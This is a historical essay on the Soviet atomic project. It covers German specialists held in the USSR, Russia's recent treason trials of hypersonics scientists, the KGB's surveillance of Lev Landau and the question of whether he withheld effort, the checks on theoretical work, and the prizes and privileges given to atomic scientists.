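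Von Ardenne also agreed in writing, but he expected a short stay. On 21 May 1945 he flew to Moscow, believing he would sign an agreement on a new institute. At the airfield an interpreter asked whether he had brought his children, which gave him an idea of what was coming. Ten minutes after he left for the airport in Berlin, about a hundred soldiers had arrived at his laboratory and told everyone to pack. They filled about 750 boxes, taking timber from a bowling alley when they ran out of wood for the crates.

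Nikolaus Riehl had the least choice of the three. He was chief scientist of the Auer company, Germany's main producer of uranium metal, and had moved to a village west of Berlin, hoping the British or Americans would get there first. Two Soviet physicists dressed as colonels found him in mid-May and asked him to come to Berlin for a few days of discussions. They kept him in a guarded house, and on 9 June the Soviets flew him to Moscow with his family and some of his staff. He returned ten years later. Riehl could probably have refused the two physicists, as Oleynikov points out, but he must have known that soldiers could come for him next.

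Many less famous specialists came because they were hungry or already prisoners. Max Steenbeck, a physicist and former Siemens director, was in a camp in Poznań when he wrote to the NKVD about his scientific training. He was soon recovering near Moscow on a diet of cream, and later led work on centrifuges for separating isotopes. Like a Soviet engineer offered a place in a prison institute, he had to choose between a laboratory and a camp, so his consent is weak evidence that he wanted the work.

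The Germans could earn large rewards. According to the CIA, Riehl received more than 250,000 roubles in prizes and bonuses, along with "other considerations". Other Germans won Stalin Prizes. For many of them, the regular food parcels to relatives in Germany mattered at least as much. One German had gone to work for the Americans at six dollars a day, and his wife told him that even life in Russia would be better.

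The Germans also had some room to bargain, but only about their work. The equipment from Hertz's Berlin laboratory never reached his new institute on the Black Sea, because Soviet institutes had priority. Hertz warned that if he had to work with the equipment of 1900, he would produce the physics of 1900, and his supplies soon improved.

Von Ardenne negotiated what he would work on. By his own account, Beria told him in 1945 that his institute must build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne reckoned that anyone who did so would never see Germany again, so he proposed that his group enrich uranium while Soviet scientists built the bomb. Beria's committee agreed after half an hour's discussion. Von Ardenne's recollection is the only source for this story, which conveniently puts some distance between him and the weapon. But his reasoning was sound, and it points to a weakness of exit control, since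 people who expect secrets to keep them from going home have a strong reason to avoid learning them.

Soviet officials had their own reasons to keep the Germans away from the bomb. The CIA found that the Germans worked under guard on duty and off, and that Soviet groups often worked on the same problems in parallel. These groups saw the German results but seldom shared their own. Even so, the CIA estimated that Riehl's group probably brought forward the production of uranium metal by six to twelve months. By mid-1946 his plant was making about a ton of pure metal a month.

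### Two and a half years of waiting

By about 1950 the project no longer needed most of the Germans, but the authorities did not send them straight home. When Riehl asked to leave his plant, officials offered him a job extracting uranium from Estonian shale. He declined, and they gave him a place at Laboratory B in the Urals. In the autumn of 1952 the authorities gathered most of the Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, took them off all secret work and let them publish papers for the first time. Some studied semiconductors or the separation of rare earths. The first group went home in March 1955, and nearly all the others followed by the end of that year.

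The CIA called this a "cooling off" period. It gave the Germans' knowledge time to go out of date. A document published by the National Security Archive mentions a joint British and American programme, DRAGON, that identified Germans in the Soviet project and tried to find out when they would return. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how traces of the Germans helped the CIA piece together the early Soviet programme.

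The delay did not stop the Germans from talking. By 1957 the CIA had detailed reports on five institutes where they had worked, and a list of Soviet colleagues that included glassblowers and bookkeepers. But it concluded that the Germans had contributed nothing directly to weapons design or plutonium production, so they had little to tell about either. Keeping them out of that work probably protected more secrets than delaying their release did. Those who had done what the state asked were held for another two and a half years because they had been useful.

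### Treason cases in Novosibirsk

Russian scientists can travel far more freely than their Soviet predecessors, but the state has begun to punish some of them afterwards for foreign contacts. The main group of cases concerns hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound, which Russia applies in its newest missiles. T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* counts eleven scientists prosecuted since 2015. Three of them have died, including Dmitry Kolker, whom the FSB, today's security service, took from a hospital bed in 2022 while he had advanced pancreatic cancer.

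Four of the eleven cases centre on the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk. Three of the men worked there, and Vladislav Galkin, who taught in Tomsk, often wrote papers with two of them.

| Scientist | Sentence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov | 14 years | May 2024 |
| Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director | 15 years | September 2024 |
| Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82 | 12½ years | May 2026 |
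| Vladislav Galkin, aged 71 | 12½ years | May 2026 |

The last two men's sentences are not yet final. Kommersant reported that an appeal court began hearing the case on 29 October 2026, then adjourned so that doctors could examine Galkin. Both men remained under house arrest. The case may have started with an article on gas dynamics they published in an Iranian journal.

The courts heard these cases in secret, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. Trevelyan (2026) reports in *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial* that, according to supporters, the security services had cleared the men's papers and conference trips in advance. If so, the men went to prison despite following the rules of exit control.

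Nothing in the public record suggests that any of the four had refused to work for the state. Zvegintsev's name appears on a patent from 2025, two years after his arrest, for a grenade-launcher round that destroys drones. Shiplyuk, who now works in a prison sewing shop, has repeatedly asked the authorities to use his skills. He has also suggested secret research centres like the old prison institutes, but nobody has taken up the idea. A colleague at his institute told T-invariant that the FSB wants arrests to report and that the state does not much care about keeping talented people. Beria's police also arrested useful specialists, but often put them back to work.

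Prosecutions have continued elsewhere. In July 2026 a Moscow judge ordered a space researcher detained on treason charges (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations*, 2026).

After the first Novosibirsk arrests, a group of young researchers met the regional FSB to ask what they could safely do. The answer was roughly "Just work well and don't do anything bad." That gave them no rule to follow, and some have since given up research. One scientist at the institute knows three young colleagues who left after the arrests, and Shiplyuk's son has moved from the institute to the IT industry. A travel ban would not have kept them in hypersonics, because they could change careers without going abroad.

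## Surveillance and reluctant work: the case of Lev Landau

The Soviet authorities could keep a scientist in the country without knowing how hard he was working, and they tried to find out through surveillance. The theorist Lev Landau is a good case for judging what they could learn, because the security police recorded what he said in private about secret work and the bomb project recorded what his group calculated for it.

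### Arrest and release

In December 1936 Landau quarrelled with the rector of Kharkiv University, where he taught part-time, and seven colleagues resigned their teaching posts in support. The purge soon reached the university, and speakers at a public meeting called the resignations a strike against the Soviet system. Landau disappeared, and several weeks later his friends learned that he had taken a job at Kapitsa's institute in Moscow (Kozhevnikov, Physics World, 2002). The move may have saved his life. When the NKVD arrested Shubnikov and other Kharkiv physicists in the summer of 1937, the prisoners named Landau in forced confessions, but he was in another city and the police did not come for him until late April 1938.

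The evidence against Landau included a May Day leaflet in the name of an invented "anti-fascist workers' party", which called on people to save socialism from Stalin's clique. Historians and colleagues have disagreed about whether the leaflet was real. Kozhevnikov thinks that it probably was, and that Landau dictated or at least approved it. The same historian, under the spelling Kojevnikov (1997), counts Landau among the leaflet's three authors in *Zwischen Ruhm und Verfolgung*. Landau's pupil Boris Ioffe (not Abram Ioffe of the Leningrad institute) doubts all this in his memoir *Bez retushi* (2004). He points out that the file contains only a typed copy, that the main charge was sabotage, and that the police shot people for much less. Yet Landau's friend Moisei Korets, the supposed author, got ten years in the camps, later extended by another ten, and lived into the 1980s.

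Korets said in the 1970s, as a free man, that he had written the leaflet. This supports Kozhevnikov's view, although Boris Ioffe suggests that it was easier for Korets to say so than to admit that he had signed a false confession under torture. The dispute is hard to settle because the police obtained their evidence by force. Their later reports on Landau are more useful, since they record what he said to people he trusted.

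Kapitsa appealed to Stalin on the day Landau was arrested, without effect. A year later he made a more practical argument to Molotov: he had found strange effects in liquid helium and needed Landau to explain them. He asked that Landau at least be allowed to do research in prison. Holloway writes in The New York Review of Books that the NKVD called Kapitsa in at the end of April 1939 and asked him to write to Beria vouching for Landau's behaviour. Kapitsa promised in writing to keep Landau from further "counter-revolutionary" acts, and the NKVD released Landau. Boris Ioffe heard Landau say that he would not have survived another two months.

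Landau proved Kapitsa right in 1941, when he published the theory of superfluidity for which he later won the Nobel Prize. But he had been released only after Kapitsa made himself answerable for his conduct. The authorities never withdrew the charges, so they could have reopened the case at any time. After Kapitsa lost the institute in 1946, Landau no longer had a protector, and his new superiors had urgent work for him.

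### What his group calculated

Landau worked for the project in two places. Throughout 1946 he headed the theoretical section of Laboratory No. 3, Alikhanov's reactor laboratory in Moscow, and he stayed on half-time until 1958. Boris Ioffe, who joined in 1950, recalled that Landau came every Wednesday for the experimenters' seminar and then spent an hour or two talking with the theorists about anything from physics to politics. Landau's group at Kapitsa's old institute calculated how the bombs would behave.

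Kiselev (2008), in *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project*, studied the First Chief Directorate's documents on this work. He concluded that Landau made important contributions to the calculations that supported the first atomic and hydrogen bomb designs, and to the theory of heterogeneous reactors, in which the uranium sits in separate pieces inside the material that slows the neutrons. The documents are good evidence of what Landau's group handed in, but much weaker evidence of what he could have done if he had wanted to.

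The hardest task was the calculation for Sakharov's thermonuclear design, known as the *sloyka*, or layer cake. *Landau, Sakharov, and thermonuclear instabilities* (2019) reproduces the historian Gennady Gorelik's description of the work from *The World of Andrei Sakharov*. The Americans had put off a similar problem until they had computers, but Landau's group had to solve theirs by hand. Existing methods would have taken years and the group had only months, so they needed a new method. While developing it, they found that a calculation of this kind could be unstable, so its answer might have nothing to do with the bomb.

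A much simpler problem, the spread of heat along a rod, shows what instability means. To calculate it, one divides the rod into equally spaced points and time into short steps. The simplest rule for finding the next temperature at point *j* is

*new u(j) = u(j) + r × [u(j+1) − 2u(j) + u(j−1)]*

Here *u(j)* is the present temperature at that point. The number *r* is larger when the time steps are longer, and smaller when the points are further apart. Suppose rounding has left a tiny error that is positive at one point, negative at the next, and so on. The rule multiplies this error by 1 − 4*r* at every step. If *r* is 0.25, the error vanishes after one step. If *r* is 1, the error triples and changes sign at every step, so an error of one part in a million is larger than the answer after thirteen steps. A person could therefore do every sum correctly and still get a meaningless answer. Shorter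 time steps prevent this but require far more arithmetic, which people working by hand to a deadline did not have time for.

The project had given the same calculation to a second group, under the mathematician Andrei Tikhonov, in case the first one failed. Tikhonov's group denied that the stability problem existed. Beria could not wait for the two groups to settle the dispute in the usual way, so the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh chaired a closed meeting lasting several days. On his advice, Nikolai Pavlov, a state security general who helped run the weapons programme, ordered everyone to accept the view of Landau's group. Tikhonov's group then switched to the new method.

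This episode is strong evidence that Landau's group was not doing careless work. The group raised a difficulty that nobody had asked it to find. A team that wanted only to satisfy its superiors could have used an ordinary method, agreed with Tikhonov's team and handed in a wrong answer, knowing that the two teams would share the blame. Some of the credit belongs to Landau's colleagues, who may have felt differently about the bomb than he did.

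### The KGB's report of December 1957

On 19 December 1957 the KGB completed a long report on Landau, which survives in English as *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (1957). Vladimir Kirillin, the physicist who headed the Central Committee's science department, had asked for it. His request may have concerned foreign travel, since Landau wanted to go abroad and the KGB devoted several pages to whether he would come back. An unnamed person close to Landau advised against letting him go, saying that Landau thought more about his mistresses than about his son.

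The KGB monitored Landau through listening devices and "many agents" around him. After the Soviet army crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, KGB officers overheard him at home telling visitors that criminals ran the country and that he was ready to kneel before Hungary. He also called Lenin the first fascist and discussed whether the country had any generals suitable for a coup. The officers did not always know who he was talking to, and they admitted that technical faults had spoiled part of one recording.

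The earliest conversation that the KGB clearly picked up with a listening device dates from September 1956, more than a year after Landau had left the bomb work. For the years when he was doing calculations for the *sloyka*, the KGB seems to have depended on what informers told its predecessor, the MGB. An informer could misremember Landau's words or make them sound worse to please an officer. Landau may also have chosen his words to suit his listener. In the summer of 1953 he criticised the country's leaders over the Beria affair to one informer, then told another that he had been wrong.

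In the first of three passages about how hard Landau worked, the KGB wrote that in 1952 he was determined to do as little as possible on an important assignment for the nuclear weapons ministry. It quoted him as saying that a reasonable person should stay as far as he could from practical work of this kind, and that anyone refusing such projects or withdrawing from them should do so "very carefully". The phrase "as little as possible" is the KGB's summary, not a quotation. In the quotation, Landau recommended keeping out of the work, not doing it badly.

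The second passage comes from January 1953, when the official campaign against Jews was at its height. Landau told a close friend, also a scientist, that he would do only pure science if it were not for "Clause 5", the line in a Soviet passport that recorded his Jewish nationality. Secret work gave him some influence, he said. He had no interest in working for the good of the motherland, because the state had reduced him to "an educated slave" and that determined everything. (Kozhevnikov gives the phrase as "scientific slave". Both are probably translations of the same Russian words, since *uchyony* can mean either a learned person or a scientist.)

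In the third, near the start of the report, the KGB gave its own assessment. Experts thought Landau capable of new discoveries, but in practice he mostly took on specific tasks, which he performed "in good faith". This is close to a definition of reluctant compliance. It also fits poorly with the claim about 1952, and the KGB did not try to reconcile the two.

The report gets some dates wrong. It puts Landau's arrest in 1939, the year of his release, and has him working in 1952 for the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which the government did not create until mid-1953. These errors do not discredit the dated conversations, but they suggest that the compilers were careless about the early years, the period of the remark about doing as little as possible.

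The translation also needs caution, because nobody has verified it and its editor rewrote some of the English. The passages on Hungary also appear in a second, abridged version, KGB (1957), which has Landau praising a "warrior-nation" where the longer text has a "heroic nation". The sense is the same in both, so the longer translation is probably reliable on his general meaning. The exact wording of his remarks about secret work is less certain.

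### The careful exit

Landau followed his own advice to refuse with care. In late March 1955 Zavenyagin, by then the minister responsible for nuclear weapons, called him in with Ginzburg to discuss secret work. On the way Landau warned Ginzburg not to ask for him to be involved. He had already told an informer that he would never agree to do such work again, and had complained that Zeldovich kept thinking up tricks to involve him. The minister received him politely. Landau soon convinced those present that he should not take part, but he felt unable to refuse a request to discuss the problems occasionally. He told the informer afterwards that there would be no such discussions.

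By this account, Landau refused completely without ever having to say so. He made the minister a small concession at no loss to himself, and the minister did not have to report that a famous physicist had defied him. Yakov Terletsky, a physicist at Moscow University, had used much the same technique in the autumn of 1943, when Kurchatov invited him to join the uranium work. In a memoir he wrote in 1973, *Operation "Interrogation of Niels Bohr"* (1994), Terletsky recalls saying that he wanted to finish his doctoral dissertation first. He suggested another physicist, Vasily Fursov, who was then at the front. Fursov was in Moscow within about two months, so Kurchatov lost little time.

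In 1952 the management of Landau's institute set up a second theoretical department under Vladimir Fock because it thought Landau's had too many Jews. The institute's party secretary, a theorist named Khozyainov, then tried to put Fock in charge of both departments. Boris Ioffe had warned Landau against taking Khozyainov as a student, but Landau replied that the man had passed his entrance exams. Landau therefore had good reason to think in January 1953 that he needed the protection of secret work. Ioffe believes that Stalin's death that March stopped the plan to put Fock in charge. By 1955 Beria was dead too, and Landau's reason for staying in secret work had largely gone.

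Nobody seems to have punished him for leaving, or for what the KGB overheard. He lost his half-time post at Alikhanov's laboratory in 1958, but only because the government had banned second jobs, and Zeldovich lost his for the same reason. Landau went on running his department in Moscow until a car crash ended his career in January 1962. The KGB also knew that in May 1957 he had told a visiting American physicist, Victor Weisskopf, that Tamm had done calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and that Landau himself had taken part to a lesser extent. This was a breach of secrecy that could have led to his death in Stalin's time.

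### Did he withhold effort?

The main evidence that Landau withheld effort is the 1952 passage. But his group developed the new method of calculation, its most valuable known work, in 1951 and 1952, the same period as the KGB's claim. In January 1953 he complained that he was falling behind in pure science, which also suggests that the secret work was taking up a good deal of his time. The state decorated him for his part in both bombs. These awards are weak evidence of effort, since officials could not fully judge the results they honoured, but they do show that his superiors were satisfied.

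The KGB's failure to mention any late calculations or suspicious mistakes is also evidence that Landau did not grossly neglect his work. Its officers were collecting everything to his discredit, down to his love affairs, and had informers among his colleagues, so they would surely have included any such report. They may have missed some subtle form of slacking, but gross neglect would have been hard to hide from the people doing calculations beside him.

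There is very little evidence that Landau did his assigned tasks badly, or even slowly, but he seems to have withheld initiative. He was one of the best theorists in the country, yet in the early 1950s he was doing computational mathematics on assignments from Sakharov, who was thirteen years younger. In sharp contrast to Sakharov, Landau is not known to have contributed any ideas for a weapon design.

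Landau's modesty about his abilities might have kept him from inventing a bomb even if he had wanted one. He rated himself a physicist of the second class, and Boris Ioffe recalls him asking how anyone could solve a problem without knowing the answer in advance. Ioffe thinks this modesty kept Landau from attempting some of the deepest questions in physics, where he had no political reason to hold back. If Landau did keep useful ideas to himself, informers could not have reported them unless he mentioned them.

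### What the other checks could catch

Informers and microphones recorded Landau's opinions. From these records the authorities could correctly conclude that he wanted to leave, but an officer who relied on them alone would probably also have concluded that he was a saboteur. The project had other kinds of checks, which differed greatly in how much they could reveal about the work itself.

Beria's representatives at the nuclear plants watched production. A resident official could notice a missed deadline, an idle workshop or a batch of spoiled metal and find out who was responsible, which made crude sabotage dangerous. This supervision was less useful against a theorist, who could submit a wrong calculation on time.

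The security police assigned bodyguards to the most important physicists. These guards were even further from the work, but they could report where a man went and whom he met. Guards also protected the project's papers. When Terletsky took secret documents to a meeting in October 1945, a captain with a cocked pistol rode with him, although the journey was only about a third of a kilometre.

The police could detect a missing document, and took the loss extremely seriously, but they had no comparable way of noticing that a physicist had stopped thinking about a problem. The data for the *sloyka* calculation reached Landau's group on a single sheet of graph paper, handwritten because no typist was trusted with it. The sheet went on to the institute where Tikhonov's group worked and disappeared there, perhaps destroyed by someone who mistook it for a rough draft. According to Sakharov, the ministry's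 head of security came on a Saturday and spent nearly an hour with the institute's security chief, who shot himself on Monday morning.

Beria tried to make up for his own ignorance by asking other physicists. In September 1945 he had Terletsky appointed to Department S, a new NKVD office under General Pavel Sudoplatov that handled stolen atomic documents. The memoir's editors, including Kozhevnikov, believe that Beria did not fully trust Kurchatov's team and wanted his own physicist, independent of it. Terletsky suited him because he came from Moscow University, whose physicists were rivals of those in the Academy of Sciences.

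On 24 October Beria asked Terletsky what he thought of Kurchatov. Terletsky had thought throughout August and September that Kurchatov had achieved nothing, but he answered that Kurchatov was a major scientist. When Beria pressed him for what others said, he replied that they said the same. A month earlier his colleague, the physicist F. A. Korolev (not the rocket designer), had given Sudoplatov's officials his honest opinion of the country's leading physicists, and the officials had called him a nihilist. Terletsky saw Korolev leave the interview upset. An expert could in principle have exposed a colleague's poor work, but he had to be willing to report it to the head of the secret police.

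Stolen Western data offered a way to check scientists' work that did not depend on a colleague's willingness to accuse them. Department S held about 10,000 pages, mostly American, including measurements of nuclear reactions, descriptions of reactors and notes on bomb tests. Translators left out the authors' names. Terletsky and another physicist summarised the reports for the Technical Council, which decided who should see them, and officials described them only as material from "Bureau No. 2". If a Soviet laboratory had deliberately reported a false value for a nuclear constant, someone with access to the American figure could have spotted the difference, even if the laboratory did not know that figure existed.

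Comparing the scientists' numbers with the stolen ones was probably the best protection against deliberate errors in the first bomb, which followed the American design. Its main weakness was that a discrepancy might equally mean the stolen figure was wrong. Kurchatov and his senior colleagues made the comparisons, so it was a better check on their subordinates than on them. Beria does not seem to have relied on the documents alone, since in November 1945 he sent Terletsky to Copenhagen to question Niels Bohr, though the editors think the project gained little from the visit.

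The documents were much less help with the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) describes the collection that Russian intelligence released in 1992 as extraordinarily detailed. The collection covers 1941 to 1946. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on American thermonuclear ideas up to 1946, but those ideas later proved unworkable. Sakharov came to believe that Zeldovich's first design was based on such intelligence. If so, a theorist whose results disagreed with the stolen material could have looked incompetent or disloyal even though he was right.

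Tamm's group, which PBS says was formed at Kurchatov's request in 1948, found the fault in Zeldovich's design. Duplicate teams were the project's most effective check on theoretical work before a test, because the second team could examine the reasoning as well as compare the answers. A physicist who planned to hand in a false result had to assume that someone equally good was working on the same problem.

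Even so, a disagreement between two teams did not show which was wrong, or whether anyone had acted in bad faith. An official who compared the results of Landau's and Tikhonov's groups, and knew what Landau said in private, might easily have suspected the wrong group. Keldysh could resolve the dispute because he understood the mathematics. Pavlov then ordered both teams to use the same method, which removed part of the benefit of having two. They could still catch each other's arithmetic errors, but a flaw in the method would have misled them both until the test of August 1953.

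## Pay, housing and honours for atomic scientists

Stalin discussed money and comfort with Kurchatov early in the project. These might persuade a physicist to share an idea he had kept to himself, which a second team could not do even though it could catch a wrong calculation.

### The meeting of 25 January 1946

Stalin received Kurchatov for an hour that evening, with Molotov and Beria present. Kurchatov's notes survive in two English translations, *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov ... and Stalin* (1946) and *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov* (1946). Stalin told him not to waste time on small-scale work but to proceed "on a Russian scale", with the utmost help from the state. He also advised against looking for cheap ways, in effect answering Kapitsa, who had asked for a cheaper way in his letter of 25 November.

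In the first translation, Stalin wants the work done quickly and crudely, but in the second he says this is not necessary. The first is probably right, because in it he goes on to say that great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, all began crude.

Stalin thought scientists were so modest that they did not notice they lived badly. He said that although the country had suffered greatly, it could always arrange for several thousand people to live well, and several thousand more "better than very well", with their own dachas and cars. He also mentioned prizes for great achievements, such as solving the atomic problem.

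In the same hour as the discussion of dachas for scientists, someone questioned the loyalty of Kapitsa, Alikhanov and two other physicists. Stalin's successors still rewarded Alikhanov at the end of 1953, giving him 300,000 roubles, a car, a furnished dacha and a double salary for his heavy-water reactor.

### The prize decree of March 1946

In March 1946 the government raised salaries across Soviet science, including those of people who had nothing to do with the bomb. The atomic project paid even more. In *Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project*, Evgeny Artemov (2020) gives the example of Boris Litvinov, later a chief designer of nuclear warheads, who came to KB-11 as a student for practical training. He received a laboratory assistant's salary of 1,000 roubles a month plus a 75 per cent supplement. The total of 1,750 roubles was the minimum for research staff there and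 almost three times the national average wage.

Litvinov was also surprised to find almost everything he could want in the shops. Soviet money was of limited use without access to goods, so the project's leading figures had special shops of their own.

On 21 March 1946 the government fixed prizes for atomic results that nobody had yet achieved. Alexander Kozlov (2024), in *Prizes for Scientific Work on Special Government Assignments*, details the secret decree, which created five grades of prize. The leader of the winning work would receive 1 million roubles for a first prize, and 700,000, 500,000, 250,000 or 100,000 for the lower grades. His three to five main colleagues would share half as much as he got, and everyone else who had worked on the problem would share another sum of the same size. A first prize could cost the state 2 million roubles in cash alone. By comparison, the first Stalin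 Prizes for scientists, under the 1939 decree reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Stalin Prizes and Scholarships* (1939), were worth 100,000 roubles each.

The government specified which achievements would earn prizes. A tested atomic bomb, an industrial method of making plutonium and a proven defence against atomic bombs each earned a first prize. Equipment to protect workers at nuclear installations earned a third prize, and a new way of making pure beryllium earned a fourth. Officials could pay between 10 and 50 per cent of a prize before the final decision on it, so a team did not always have to wait for a bomb test to receive some money.

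Kozlov points out that an atomic scientist could know beforehand what a particular result was worth, whereas for other prizes the state normally named a field and held a competition. Setting rewards in advance suited the problems that Kurchatov's people could already list. It was less suited to an idea such as Sakharov's thermonuclear design, which does not appear among the grounds for a prize because nobody had thought of it yet, so the government had to decide its value afterwards. At the end of 1953 it gave Sakharov and Tamm 500,000 roubles each and awarded a separate prize for Ginzburg's suggestion of using lithium-6 in the bomb.

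### What Kurchatov received in 1949

Beria reported the results of the first test to Stalin on 28 October 1949, two months after the explosion, and the awards followed the next day, according to the Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested*. Kurchatov's share was as follows:

- the title of Hero of Socialist Labour, and a Stalin Prize of the first class
- 1 million roubles, of which he had already received half
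- a furnished house and a furnished dacha, built at the state's expense, as his own property
- a ZIS-110 limousine, which he already had
- a double salary for as long as he worked on atomic energy
- free schooling for his children at any Soviet institution
- free travel by rail, water and air within the Soviet Union, for life for himself and his wife, and for children until they came of age

An average worker earned 600 roubles a month, or 7,200 a year, so Kurchatov's million was worth about 139 years of average pay, and the half still owed to him was worth about 69 years. He was already well housed. Weapons and Warfare, a history website, describes an eight-room house with parquet floors and marble fireplaces that Stalin had built for him at his laboratory in 1946, when tens of thousands of rural families were living in dugouts.

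The 1946 promises included a research trip abroad of three to six months every three years for the leader of a first-prize project, but Kozlov's account of the 1949 awards mentions only travel inside the Soviet Union. This is not surprising, since the man who had just built the bomb was among the people least likely to get permission to go abroad.

For everything else, the awards to the most senior people followed the 1946 scale closely. The government gave 177 people Stalin Prizes for atomic work that October, and the rewards fell steeply with rank:

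| Recipient | Cash each (roubles) | Years of average pay | Property | Double salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurchatov, Khariton | 1,000,000 | 139 | House and dacha | Yes |
| Nikolai Dollezhal, Vitaly Khlopin, Andrei Bochvar | 700,000 | 97 | House or dacha | Yes |
| Kirill Shchelkin | 250,000 | 35 | Dacha | No |
| Landau | 100,000 | 14 | None listed | No |
| B. A. Olisov | 15,000 | 2 | None listed | No |

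The three men in the second row had led the work on the plutonium reactor and on the chemistry and metallurgy of plutonium. Riehl, the German uranium specialist, also received 700,000 roubles, far more than the roughly 250,000 the CIA had heard about. According to Scientific Russia's *Kirill Selkin*, Shchelkin had put the detonating charge into the bomb and pressed the launch button. He received a quarter of what Kurchatov did.

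The size of a cash award did not always match the rank of the title. Landau received 100,000 roubles and a Stalin Prize of the second class, while the physicist Mikhail Sadovsky received the same sum and a first-class prize. R. S. Ambartsumyan, who had developed a protective coating for uranium blocks, received 100,000 roubles but no laureate's title, while Olisov received 15,000 roubles and a second-class prize. Kozlov does not explain these cases. Officials may have treated money and public standing as separate rewards, or the mismatches may just have come from many people arguing over the list.

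### The story of the punishment list

According to a well-known story, Beria graded the awards by what would have happened to each man if the bomb had failed. PBS's *Russian Politicians, Officials and Administrators* says that those he would have had shot became Heroes of Socialist Labour, and those who would have received the longest prison terms got the Order of Lenin. Weapons and Warfare reports only that the highest awards went to the people who would have been shot first.

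Neither PBS nor the website names a witness. The website does report Holloway's view in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the story may be apocryphal but accurately reflects how the scientists felt. PBS could easily have taken the story from the same book, so the two should probably not count as separate sources.

The awards can also be explained without such a list. The government had attached the title of Hero to the leader's first prize in March 1946, more than three years before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. And the people with the most responsibility would have come at the top of either list, so a resemblance between the two would prove very little. (The Order of Lenin was not purely a lesser award, either. The biography *Igor Vasilyevich* records that Kurchatov received one along with his Hero's title.)

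The threat of punishment was real, though. In September 1949, between the test and the awards, Beria visited the new gas-diffusion plant in the Urals, which was failing to enrich uranium to the required quality. Artemov cites A. M. Petrosyants, an official of the First Chief Directorate, who recalled that Beria gave the specialists three months to succeed and told them otherwise to "dry rusks", a Russian expression for getting ready for prison. By the end of 1950 the plant was producing more per day than its designers had planned. In December 1951 Isaak Kikoin, who led the diffusion work, received 500,000 roubles, a car, a furnished dacha and a double salary, the largest award of that year. Scientists who had seen Beria threaten a group and then reward its leader could easily believe in a secret list without evidence of one.

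### Did the rewards buy effort?

The state could have used privileges to reward effort, to threaten scientists with their loss, and to separate atomic scientists from colleagues outside the project. Kozlov stresses reward, arguing that the prizes in the 1946 decree motivated people because they knew in advance what they could earn. As evidence, he points to the successful test three years later. But the test would have followed the decree even if the prizes had made no difference. The decree was also secret, and staff could read only the parts that concerned them.

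Project leaders tried to recruit scientists by promising them the best living conditions and better research facilities than anywhere else. Sakharov turned down two such offers, in 1946 and 1947, but was ordered to join in 1948. *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb* quotes him as saying that "nobody bothered to ask my consent". He then came up with the project's most valuable original idea. He later recalled being drawn by the grandeur of the problems and by the chance to prove to himself what he could do.

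For managers, an offer of benefits and an order to work could come in the same conversation. Yefim Slavsky, a senior official who had himself been transferred against his will, told the engineer B. V. Brokhovich that he had landed in paradise and would have three-month holidays in the Crimea and the Caucasus. When Brokhovich tried to decline, Slavsky shouted that he would work anyway, and that guards would march him there if necessary. It is hard to see the holidays as an incentive to take the job if Brokhovich could not refuse it.

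The large cash award Landau received in October 1949 did not make him any happier with secret work, which he left at the first safe opportunity. According to the KGB, an informer had reported in 1948 that Landau called an American scientist who wanted to move to the Soviet Union a fool and wished he could change places with him. Landau's group developed its new method of calculation in 1951 and 1952, after the award, but it had been assigned that work.

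Pay probably mattered more to ordinary staff. Artemov cites a later survey of residents in one of the closed cities. Of those recruited in those years, three quarters said they had expected better housing, and 70 per cent good pay and supplies. Only 36 per cent said they had been looking for interesting work. They were recalling their motives decades later, but their answers are plausible because the war had left 25 million people homeless, according to PBS. The survey provides little evidence about the much smaller group who did the work that needed original ideas.

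### What a scientist could lose

A reward can also keep scientists in their jobs if leaving means losing it. Most of Kurchatov's rewards were poorly suited to this. The cash was his once paid, he owned the house and dacha, and the free travel was for life. Ownership gave little protection in a country where the police could seize anything, but a scientist who merely changed jobs might have kept all of these. The double salary, however, stopped when he left atomic work, as did access to the shops of a closed city.

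The decree of 31 December 1953 promised Tamm double pay for as long as he worked on special assignments, but he gave this up quite readily and went back to academic physics in Moscow at about that time. Artemov writes that well-known scientists began to leave the project only after the government abolished the Special Committee, on the day of Beria's arrest. The rewards of December 1953 were still generous, so a loss of privilege does not explain why they left. They may have felt that the work was done once the thermonuclear bomb had exploded in August. But fear of Beria, or the impossibility of getting permission to leave, seems to have kept them there more than the dachas had.

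High honours did not make people cautious either. Kapitsa had been a Hero of Socialist Labour for only a few months when he wrote his letters about Beria. Most of what he lost the following year came with his job. Sakharov had become a Hero for the third time by 1962, according to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*. He went on to criticise the government in public for more than a decade, and in January 1980, years after his weapons work had ended, it stripped him of his titles and exiled him to the city of Gorky.

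These scientists were unusually stubborn and had international reputations, at least by the time they were punished. A junior engineer had proportionally more to lose, and managers constantly used this as leverage. An employee who repeatedly failed to complete his assignments could receive a reprimand that cut off some of his benefits, and absence or repeated lateness could lead to a criminal sentence. In nine months of 1950, KB-11 disciplined 378 people, about one in ten of its staff, and sent 86 of them to court.

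Senior managers could lose their jobs if a rival factory won a contract. In 1946 factories in Gorky and Leningrad each built twenty diffusion machines, and the Gorky design won the contract for the first part of the enrichment plant. The Leningrad factory replaced the heads of its design offices and won the contract for the second part. The director of the Gorky factory, who was also its chief designer, then lost both jobs. Artemov says the best that could happen to a senior person who left voluntarily was the end of his career.

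### Separation from colleagues outside

The residents of the atomic cities ate noticeably better than other Soviet citizens, who called them *chocolatniki*, or chocolate people. In 1953 Lazar Kaganovich, one of the country's most senior politicians, complained that the cities had become like health resorts. This resentment may have been useful to the state, because a physicist who complained about his treatment could expect little sympathy from people who queued for bread. His neighbours in the city also had as much to lose as he did.

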